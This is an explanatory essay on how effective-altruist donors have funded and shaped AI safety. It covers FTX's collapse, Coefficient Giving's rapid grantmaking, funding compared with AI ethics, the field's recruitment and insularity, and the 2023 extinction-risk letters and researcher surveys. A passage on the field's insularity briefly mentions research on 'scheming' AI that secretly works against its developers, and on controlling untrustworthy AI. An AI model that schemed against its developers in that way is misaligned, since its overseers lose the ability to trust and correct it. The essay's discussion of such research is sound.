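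*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, cites a New York Times report that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations. But FTX spent $500 million of that on shares in Anthropic. According to the article, the Future Fund earmarked $30 million for AI safety.

The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quotes their open letter, which warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Some grantees lost money they expected, and others had to worry about returning money they had already received, because a bankrupt company's managers can try to recover its past gifts for its creditors. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that at least 20 researchers at leading universities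 had grants of more than $100,000 each.

FTX's new managers considered recovering $6.5 million from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, as Nover reported in *Hard Numbers*. They collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits of all kinds without going to court, according to *FTX examiner report*, a post on the EA Forum. The post also says that many people with grants under $50,000 received letters asking for the money back. For two years, grantees who had spent their money didn't know whether they would have to repay it. The deadline for suing them came in November 2024, and the managers seem to have let it pass. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* concludes that grantees who hadn't been sued by then, and hadn't signed an agreement extending the deadline, should be safe.

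### Coefficient Giving's billion

FTX's collapse left Open Philanthropy as the field's dominant funder, and it has since grown enormously. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (roughly, training people and starting organisations):

| Period | Committed |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
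| 2025 | $351 million |
| August 2026 alone | $352 million |
| All of 2026 (expected) | over $1 billion |

Coefficient committed more money in one month than in the whole previous year. Its AI giving grew faster than Berger had expected in March 2026, when he warned that it might not increase dramatically that year. Funding for technical safety research had already grown from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants.

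The biggest grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, gets more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, gets $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient gave it in the previous four years. Together, the three grants come to almost $300 million, about ten times the grant to OpenAI that surprised people.

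Coefficient gives two main reasons for hurrying. Its head of AI and biosecurity grants thinks transformative AI could arrive within a few years, citing rapid gains in capability, the rise of AI agents that write code, and AI companies' revenue growth. Coefficient also expects a wave of new donors, and because organisations need time to hire and plan, it wants them to grow now so they can use that money well.

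To go faster, Coefficient has shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, is starting an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient is expanding the field very fast with fewer checks than it used to have. If AI is about to transform the world, that speed is worth a few bad grants, but it is harder to justify otherwise.

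### Other funders, and three totals for one year

Other donors are giving more too. The table gives estimates of AI safety grants in millions of dollars, based mostly on public announcements up to the summer of 2026.

| Funder | Main source of money, or role | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Moskovitz and Tuna | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advises wealthy donors | 60 | 350 |
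| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss non-profit that also invests | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 20 |
| Manifund | Open platform for fast grants | 6 | 6 |

On these numbers, Coefficient supplied nearly three-quarters of the money in 2025 and will supply a little over half in 2026. Some of the forecasts are little more than guesses. Longview's forecast assumes that the second half of the year will match the first, and the OpenAI Foundation's is an estimate of how much of a planned $1 billion for all causes will go to AI safety. Some money is also counted twice because these funders give to one another.

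The table lists $400 million for Coefficient in 2025, while Coefficient reports $351 million. The table's figure adds up all the published grants from two of Coefficient's funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly. Coefficient's figure covers only technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, so the difference probably includes grants for AI policy. The $400 million leaves out any grants that Coefficient hasn't published.

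Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), by Jacob Davis, uses a public database to report that nearly $490 million of Coefficient's roughly $840 million in grants for 2025, or 58%, went to "long-term and existential risk", and about $150 million to global health and development. But the risk category is wider than AI, and the total is smaller than the more than $1 billion that Berger says Coefficient directed that year. By Coefficient's own figures, about a third of the money went to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding.

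### Money for present harms

In October 2025, ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Mozilla, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative. *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025), an Associated Press report in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, presents it as an effort to reduce wealthy AI developers' control over the technology. The MacArthur Foundation lists five priorities: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security, which covers things like driverless cars and automated credit decisions.

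Humanity AI announced its first pooled grants, worth more than $18 million, in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* shows that $10 million of this was for an open call that hadn't yet begun. The other $8 million went to named organisations. The research institute Data & Society got $3 million for a project that brings communities together in libraries to discuss how AI should develop. Most of the other organisations got $500,000 each, including two of the best-known centres of AI ethics research, the AI Now Institute and Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Coefficient's grant to Resolution was 20 times as large as this whole round.

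Spread evenly, $500 million over five years is $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. That ratio is only a rough guide, because the totals measure different things:

- Humanity AI's $500 million is a promise by ten foundations. Much of it will be grants that they make separately, in areas where several of them already worked, and only part will go through the pooled fund.
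- It covers artists' rights and schools as well as AI ethics research.
- Coefficient's figures record commitments, some of which pay out over two or three years, and they come from a single funder in its biggest year.
- Neither total includes the salaries that universities pay ethics researchers or that AI companies pay their safety staff.

Other donors spend heavily on AI but fit neither camp. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation made more than $75 million in AI grants in 2025, some of them for farming advice and medical relief forecasts, according to Devex's *McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025). The OpenAI Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 American community organisations in the first wave of grants from a $50 million fund, and promised another $50 million for 2026, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Counting this money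 as ethics funding would make the gap look smaller, although little of it funds research on the harms that concern AI ethics researchers.

Even if the ten-to-one ratio is wrong by a factor of three, philanthropists in 2026 are spending far more on AI safety than on AI ethics. Ethics researchers didn't necessarily lose this money, because Moskovitz and Tuna might otherwise have spent it on malaria or farm animal welfare.

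### How one funder can shape a field

Open Philanthropy recognised early on that dominating a field was dangerous. In a footnote to its 2017 write-up of the OpenAI grant, it said it often hesitated to provide too much of an organisation's budget because the organisation might come to depend on it and answer mainly to it. Open Philanthropy would then have to choose between giving advice that might be bad, with no one else's advice to balance it, and leaving the organisation with almost no accountability. OpenAI had plenty of other money, but Open Philanthropy admitted that it was less comfortable about its share of other AI safety groups' funding.

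Funders most directly influence which proposals get written. In April 2023 Thorstad argued that existential risk and AI safety had risen quickly on research agendas because money was available for them, not because scholars judged them the most serious topics. Research jobs with no teaching are attractive, and some people who take them would rather study something else. In FLI's 2015 grant round, even a hint about budgets may have deterred some of the researchers whose methods turned out to matter most.

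By 2026 Coefficient's AI staff had closed an open request for proposals so that they could spend more time identifying gaps, sketching organisations to fill them and looking for founders. They expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly over $100 million. Those grantmakers are short of time, so a good organisation can go unfunded because nobody has assessed it. Berger warns in his letter against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors, but he also calls for more ambitious, hands-on grantmaking, which makes the trap harder to avoid.

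Money can also influence what researchers conclude. Thorstad thinks some will adjust their stated views to please a funder, but he points out that the effect doesn't require anyone to be insincere. Grantmakers like work that makes sense to them, so people who agree with them get funded more often, and after some years the published research favours the funder's views. A sceptic about extinction risk who doesn't get a grant may never learn whether her argument was weak or the funder just disagreed with it. She may find another funder, as DAIR did, but probably one with less money.

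Thorstad's other complaint is about prestige. EA donors have funded research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, $100,000 in prizes for papers at a single conference symposium, and $1.5 million in prizes for short arguments about AI risk. He argues that these made a movement driven largely by blogs and forum posts look more scholarly than it was. But he also admires effective altruists' willingness to fund academic research, and allows that some distortion may be unavoidable when supporting scholars.

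These mechanisms are plausible, but their effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe the papers that researchers would have written with other funding. A field can also grow because its subject has become more important, and it would have been odd for philanthropists to ignore AI after 2022. Thorstad's argument is strongest for the years before ChatGPT, when few people outside the movement would have paid for such work.

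### Is the movement paying itself?

Davis's criticism in Jacobin is harsher. He argues that effective altruism now maintains an "insular subculture based around the tech industry", and that AI safety money pays for a self-selecting community's conferences, fellowships and think tanks. Manifund's recent hiring of Caroline Ellison, who was convicted of fraud over FTX, fits this description. The $490 million he cites shows which causes Coefficient favoured, but we would also need to know how many of the recipients are effective altruists to conclude that the movement is paying itself. Tsimerman's institute, at least, is meant to bring in outsiders.

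He also argues that AI safety fails the movement's own test because it is neither tractable nor neglected. Nobody has a reliable technical plan for making advanced AI safe, and Anthropic, a company founded in the name of safety, has gone public at a value of around $1.5 trillion.

Berger and Tuna disagree with both points. Berger writes that by early 2025 more capable models had made useful safety experiments easier to run, so the main shortages were of money and people. In the Stanford PACS interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna says that companies have strong commercial reasons to make AI more capable and no comparable reasons to make sure it is safe. Their answer on neglectedness is better than Davis's objection, since investors value Anthropic for what it can sell. A stronger version of Davis's objection is that some safety research, such as training models on human feedback,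 has also made AI products much better, so companies would have had good reason to pay for it themselves.

Tuna defends risky grants more generally, arguing that governments answer to voters and companies to shareholders, while philanthropists are free to back ideas that may fail. She accepts that this means "constantly making decisions you can't fully defend yet". Thorstad sees this freedom as part of the problem, because no voter or shareholder can correct a donor who misjudges a whole field.

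Coefficient has responded to worries about concentrated funding mainly by bringing in more donors. In 2025 it directed more than $200 million from people other than Moskovitz and Tuna, more than double the amount in 2024. This protects grantees from losing their funding, as FTX's grantees did, if the couple loses its fortune or its interest. It does less to diversify opinion, because the new donors often rely on Coefficient's research and choose from grants its staff have already vetted. Tallinn's fund probably adds more independent judgement per dollar because it has its own recommenders.

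Many of the next big donors will have made their money from AI. The OpenAI Foundation ranks third in the forecasts for 2026, and Anthropic's founders have pledged much of their shares to charity. Their gifts would make safety researchers less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but would tie more of the researchers' funding to the success of the companies whose products they are supposed to test.

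## How did people come to work on AI safety?

EA donors have spent part of their AI money on finding and training people to work on AI safety. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 paper in First Monday by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, studies how this happens. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had kept meeting people at AI events who held EA and related ideas and were close-knit but not mainstream. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, she explained that the team began the study in 2022 because Bankman-Fried's money seemed likely to help this community grow. She had wondered whether it would still exist a year later, but it kept growing even after FTX collapsed.

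### A community that recruits and does research

Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. They argue that people drawn to effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one such community, and that its recruiting and its research support each other. For example, a student may decide to work on AI risk after reading a forum post, and her research may later persuade others.

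A talk notice from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, lists the four places where the team looked:

- Web forums and career advice bring people in and help them choose what to work on.
- Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive affect how urgent the work seems, and so which jobs people take.
- Research papers turn the community's worries into technical problems.
- Prize competitions pay people, including outsiders, to work on questions that the community has chosen.

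*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography, meaning the team observed the community and described how its members behave. The team found close networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and warned of a "monoculture" in which too many people think alike.

The method Ahmed and colleagues used is good at showing how members recruit and reward one another. It can't show how many AI safety workers came in through these channels, because people who post on forums aren't a representative sample of the workforce. The study also chose not to examine AI ethics or other neighbouring fields in depth, so it can't tell us whether AI safety is unusually close-knit. Evidence that people picked up a belief from their friends also doesn't show that the belief is false.

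*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) provides some evidence against a monoculture. It reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, many of whom thought the main threat was a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. But the interviewers found more opposition to such standard views than they had expected. Although the sample is small, the experts were asked about exactly the questions on which people in a monoculture should agree.

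Ahmed also seems to have misjudged how soon many members of the community expect trouble. She wrote in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture* (2023) that the idea of safety behind Britain's AI summit looked to a future "hundreds of years from now". Many people in the field expect dangerous AI within decades or sooner, and changed careers because of it. But Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) records her suggestion that researchers on fairness and accountability could use this community's community-building as a model.

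### From student group to job

The First Monday study opens with an imagined computer science student who drifts into the field. People enter at different points and skip steps, but a typical route for someone like her runs as follows:

1. She joins a student group, such as the Oxford AI Safety Initiative, which runs programmes in both technical and governance skills, according to the directory *In-person AI safety communities*. She reads books like Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.
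2. She takes a reading course on the risks from AI, such as the one run by the non-profit BlueDot.
3. She follows the debates on LessWrong and the EA Forum, begins to post there herself, and asks 80,000 Hours for free career advice.
4. She wins a place on a training programme. MATS pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, and ARENA also trains people for alignment research.
5. She takes a job at a company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, a research non-profit such as Redwood Research, or a policy group such as the Centre for the Governance of AI.

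The fourth step has become hard to get through. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's.

Early contacts help people get jobs later. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that strangers needed extra vetting, while someone he already knew was "just so much easier". Hiring acquaintances is a sensible way to save time, but it puts good applicants who never joined a student group or moved to Berkeley at a disadvantage.

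Some insiders worry about how the field recruits. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on the EA Forum, describes newcomers who are confused by the arguments but leave believing the conclusions. It warns that people who absorb bad arguments may do useless research and put off machine-learning experts, though it also considers the reply that people can do useful work without their own view of why AI is dangerous. *Now What*, a post on LessWrong, criticizes the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" that anyone who recruits two people like herself has doubled her impact. It objects that nobody would do any research if everyone followed this advice.

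Not everyone who works on AI safety came by this route or shares the ideas behind it. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors used FTX money to buy themselves out of a term's teaching and thought of it as just another grant. She also kept meeting people in EA-branded clothes who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community.

### How many people work on AI safety?

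The best-known count, from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), measures full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
| Policy, advocacy and other non-technical work | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to list every AI safety organisation he could find, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. The 2025 list has 70 technical organisations and 45 non-technical ones.

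Readers found both undercounts and overcounts. An employee of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, not 10, and that many academics work on safety at institutions that don't use the term. The list includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. The non-technical list also includes 15 people at the AI Now Institute, an AI ethics organization.

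The fivefold rise in non-technical work is doubtful. About 290 of the 489 people on that list work at organisations that already existed in 2022. Some of those organisations have grown, but McAleese probably also counted more broadly the second time. The doubling of technical research is more believable.

McAleese also fitted a curve to his data and got annual growth of 21% in technical staff. This is probably too low, because he assumed that each organisation had always been its present size, which inflates the headcount for early years. Doubling in three years implies growth of about 26% a year.

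Effective altruists didn't create all the new jobs. About 125 of the 1,100 people work at Britain's AI Security Institute or the European Union's AI Office, neither of which existed in 2022. The count dates from September 2025, and Coefficient's funding has grown sharply since, so there are probably many more people now.

### Is the field too insular?

Transformer's article argues that AI safety researchers have cut themselves off from the rest of science. (The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.) Many publish first on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum instead of in journals. To join the Alignment Forum, researchers must win existing members' trust, usually by posting good work on LessWrong. A job in alignment isn't enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the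 usual machine-learning venues. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

This leads to duplicated work. Researchers in natural language processing, the older field of how computers handle text, complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering its methods. Transformer also cites a paper that compares research on "scheming" AI, meaning AI that secretly works against its developers, with studies from the 1970s in which researchers claimed to have taught apes language. Those researchers badly wanted to find language and read too much into what they saw. The paper warns that a small group of researchers who already expect AI to go rogue could make the same mistake.

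Funders, testers and companies are also closely connected. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. The centre's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. METR has also hired former staff of Coefficient and 80,000 Hours. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled these ties in good faith, but outsiders cannot easily check this, and the people best placed to notice a problem may be friends of those responsible.

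The main defence is that universities had ignored the subject. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". US public agencies had little interest in funding the work. Universities also can't afford to train the largest models, and their computer science PhD students earn about a fifth as much as a typical technical employee at OpenAI.

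Researchers also say they are short of time. Even fast conferences take about three months to publish a paper, while a forum post can get detailed criticism within a day. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, says that three months at the frontier are like three years elsewhere. Peer review in machine learning has also suffered because overworked reviewers have been handing the job to chatbots.

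The defence explains why the field grew up outside universities better than it justifies keeping so much of it outside them. Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. Fast criticism is valuable, but forum users who share an author's assumptions are unlikely to question them. An organisation that needs to move quickly can post its results at once and still pay a sceptic to look for mistakes. *Epistemic Norms* similarly proposes requiring researchers to publish their data and code and to report what happened when others tried to find flaws in their results, so that outsiders wouldn't need to rely on anyone's reputation.

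The charge of insularity also applies to only part of the field. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* describes a review of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023 in computer science conferences, interdisciplinary journals and safety-engineering outlets. Much of this literature deals with practical risks that engineers can already measure. The insular part is the one most concerned with extinction, and it has received more EA money than the rest.

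Outsiders who want to work with safety researchers may be hindered more by a lack of access than by disagreement. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) thought that safety and ethics researchers had similar goals but struggled to find each other. They welcomed conferences that bring the two groups together, though one said that even there "the safety groups have money and presence".

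Ahmed also complains about a lack of openness. Scientists funded by tobacco companies are expected to disclose that funding, but she told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise each other not to mention a project's connection to EA.

### Dropping the EA label

Some people hide their connection to effective altruism, and others no longer feel that they have one. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) justified the decision on the grounds that companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030 and that few people were working to reduce the risks. The organisation kept its old material on other causes online, but about 80% of its new content was to be about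 AGI, according to *80 000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*. That post, by a newcomer to the movement, said the decision might be right but objected to the lack of consultation.

A harsher critic on the EA Forum wrote that 80,000 Hours was in effect declaring the comparison of causes finished, though it was the core of effective altruism. The critic described a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now say only that they work on AI safety. In a lightly fictionalised account of a renamed EA group's retreat, three or four of the 25 guests were vegetarian, while the critic would once have expected about 70%. The critic had also met graduates of BlueDot's course who seemed never to have heard of existential risk. On this view, organisations that play down their original aims to win allies may forget those aims.

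These are one person's impressions, and better evidence would be hard to get. Surveys of effective altruists mostly reach people who still feel some attachment to the movement, so they provide little information about those who have left.

Arden Koehler, who runs the web programme at 80,000 Hours, replied that altruists have always had to pick an intermediate goal on the way to doing good, and that making AI go well is one. But she doesn't want to drop the movement's ideas. In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (2025), she argues that nobody yet has a reliable plan for handling AGI, so the people working on it must be able to change course. They will also face moral questions that common sense doesn't settle, such as whether AI systems should have rights, while money and power tempt them to do the wrong thing. She thinks effective altruism prepares people for this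 better than the alternatives, because rationalists care more about reasoning well than about doing good, and the professional AI safety community prefers to avoid big moral questions.

Eli Rose, who funds both AI safety and EA groups at Coefficient, agreed with her. When he started in 2020, it felt as if only effective altruism could get people thinking about catastrophic AI risk. That is no longer true, but he believes effective altruists still outperform others in the field, for example by starting new lines of research. His job is to pick such people, so he knows the field well but is not a neutral judge.

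Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of the protest group PauseAI, replied that EA work on AI safety had become "a talent program for Anthropic". She thought more recruits would learn to seek impressive jobs at AI companies, not to think flexibly. Ben West, another effective altruist, shared some of her annoyance, but estimated that effective altruists made up less than a quarter of the teams that handle misuse at leading AI companies and more than 80% of the people on the least glamorous safety projects he had worked on.

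## How did extinction risk enter public debate in 2023?

Effective altruists had funded work on extinction risk from AI since 2015, but few people outside the field noticed until the spring of 2023. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model behind ChatGPT. Eleven weeks later, on 30 May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement about the risk of human extinction from AI.

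OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor had scored in the bottom tenth. Millions of people had used ChatGPT by then, so they could see that AI was improving without relying on researchers' claims.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had run Musk's grant programme in 2015, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 29 March. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. People could keep using systems already on the market. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the pause to agree on safety rules that independent auditors could check. The letter also asked governments for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities,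 liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for safety research.

The letter asks whether we should let machines flood the internet with propaganda, automate all the jobs, build minds that might replace us, or risk losing control of civilisation. It never mentions extinction. Its references include Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a report on power-seeking AI by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, but also a well-known critique of language models by Timnit Gebru and other ethics researchers, who soon rejected the letter.

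The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) states that FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. Bengio had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, and Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures on the first day, including those of Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total eventually reached 31,810. Some early signatures were fake because the letter leaked on social media before its release and pranksters added other people's names.

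Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's largest funder, provided very little of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) money. FLI's *Finances* names Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, as its largest donor by far and says he has no role in its decisions. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles advocacy groups, values his 2021 gift at $665.8 million in cryptocurrency. It puts FLI's 2023 income at only about $625,000, with Buterin's money covering the shortfall. Open Philanthropy had given $1.9 million, according to EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*, or about 0.3% of what Buterin gave.

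FLI is connected to the movement more through people and arguments. Jaan Tallinn co-founded the institute, has donated to it and sits on its board. FLI used to state on its finances page that donors don't influence its positions, with Tallinn as the one exception. It now makes much the same point by saying that he takes part in decisions as one of five directors.

FLI denied that it was neglecting present harms. It called discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers "deeply concerning", and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act. One of the first official responses to the letter came from UNESCO, which, by FLI's account, used it to press governments to move faster on the agency's own AI ethics principles.

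### Yudkowsky in TIME

On the day the letter came out, TIME published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who hadn't signed the letter because he thought its demands were far too modest. He wrote that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, and that everyone would die if the first attempt failed. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He argued that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban, and to accept some risk of nuclear war.

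A reporter raised the article at a White House press briefing. Some effective altruists were glad that someone had said plainly what he believed, while others feared that talk of airstrikes would put off potential allies.

Yudkowsky's institute had received money from Open Philanthropy, but his argument was older than effective altruism, and an opinion article didn't need anyone to organise or fund it. He would very probably have made the argument in 2023 anyway, though perhaps to fewer readers.

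### Hinton and Bengio

On 1 May Metz reported in The New York Times that Geoffrey Hinton was leaving Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton had worked on neural networks for half a century, and in 2012 he and two graduate students at the University of Toronto had built the system that led to today's chatbots. He said part of him now regretted his life's work.

Hinton said he left because AI models had improved faster than he expected, as *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* recounts. He thought Google had acted responsibly, and he had not signed the pause letter. Of that spring's events, his departure owed the least to effective altruism and was probably the hardest for sceptics to dismiss, because he had helped to invent the technology he was warning about.

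Bengio had gone public a month earlier. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* announced that he had signed the letter on which FLI had consulted him. He has since said that using ChatGPT made him expect human-level AI much sooner. So the models seem to have changed his mind too, but the letter he signed came from an organisation with EA ties.

Hinton and Bengio had shared their Turing Award with Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta at the time. LeCun thought their fears were overblown.

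### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, released its one-sentence statement on 30 May, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it.

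The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Hinton and Bengio. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Russell, professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. CAIS checked each signature by email or in person, which avoided the problem FLI had with fake signatures.

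The statement didn't call for any specific action. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Roose that listing 30 proposals would have diluted the message, and that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the details. The lack of specific demands made the statement much easier to sign than the pause letter, which few people at the leading laboratories had supported. Altman could agree that extinction was a serious risk without having to stop training models.

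CAIS depended on EA money far more than FLI did. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5.16 million in November 2022. *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*, from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, records another $4.03 million in April 2023, the month before the statement. Open Philanthropy also paid $1.4 million for a philosophy fellowship and research prizes, and FTX had also funded CAIS.

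The grants paid for research and training as well as advocacy, and a one-sentence statement costs very little. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy made a final "exit grant" of $1.87 million, enough to run CAIS for about a year. A funder that thought of CAIS mainly as its mouthpiece would probably not have wound down its support less than five months after the statement.

The argument was familiar to effective altruists too. Toby Ord's table of existential risks lists pandemics and nuclear war alongside AI. But the statement doesn't mention the trillions of people who might live in the future, which is the part of the case most particular to the movement, so even someone who cared only about their own family could have signed it.

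### What the company chiefs said for themselves

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Biden and Vice President Harris in early May, before the CAIS statement, to discuss regulation. On 16 May Altman told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He supported licences for makers of the largest models. A week before the statement, he and two colleagues proposed an international agency for AI, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

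As Roose noted, the AI company leaders were in the unusual position of warning about a technology they were racing to build. They may have been sincere, but they also had something to gain, since rules they helped to write might burden smaller rivals more than their own companies. Amodei also had a link to effective altruism, having been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy.

Governments had taken up the subject by autumn, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November. In an October letter, FLI and the youth group Encode Justice called for American laws against both present and future harms from AI.

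### How many AI researchers were worried?

Hendrycks told Roose that people wrongly imagined there were only "a handful of doomers" in AI, when many researchers had concerns that they expressed only in private. The best-known evidence comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in October 2023, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The researchers offered $50 for taking part to everyone they could reach who had published in six leading AI venues in 2022. Of 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied.

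Some of them answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| How likely is it that… | Answers in 2023 | Median in 2022 | Median in 2023 | Mean in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances will cause this? | 1,321 | 5% | 5% | 16.2% |
| human inability to control advanced AI will cause this? | 661 | 10% | 10% | 19.4% |
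| future AI advances will cause this within 100 years? | 655 | not asked | 5% | 14.4% |

Respondents asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a higher median estimate than those asked about extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first risk is part of the second and so can't be more likely. The estimates are evidently rough. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and cite another study in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked.

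Researchers answered the 2022 survey a few months before ChatGPT came out, and the median estimates of extinction risk didn't change afterwards. On a separate question about the long-run effects of human-level AI, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction, fell from 48% to 38%. The forecast date for machines that could do every task better than people moved from 2060 to 2047. The 2022 samples for the extinction questions were small, at about 150 people each. Still, if the letters of 2023 had convinced AI researchers that extinction was possible, we would expect some sign of it in these results. It seems more likely that many of them already thought so and that the public then learned of their view.

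Awkwardly, the movement paid for this survey. AI Impacts (2023) thanked Open Philanthropy for $150,000 towards the work, and Open Philanthropy now lists the grant at $345,000. Tallinn and FLI also supported AI Impacts. The paper's acknowledgements include MacAskill, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy's Alexander Berger.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he declined because many of them took the viewpoint of an "AI-doomer". He argues that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence.

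Grace and colleagues had kept their invitations vague so that worried researchers wouldn't be more likely to take part, and their checks found no large bias. That is a good answer to the charge that only people already worried about AI replied, but a weaker one to Dietterich, who declined the survey after seeing its contents. Who responds can greatly affect the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard, and their average answer before it began was 50.5%.

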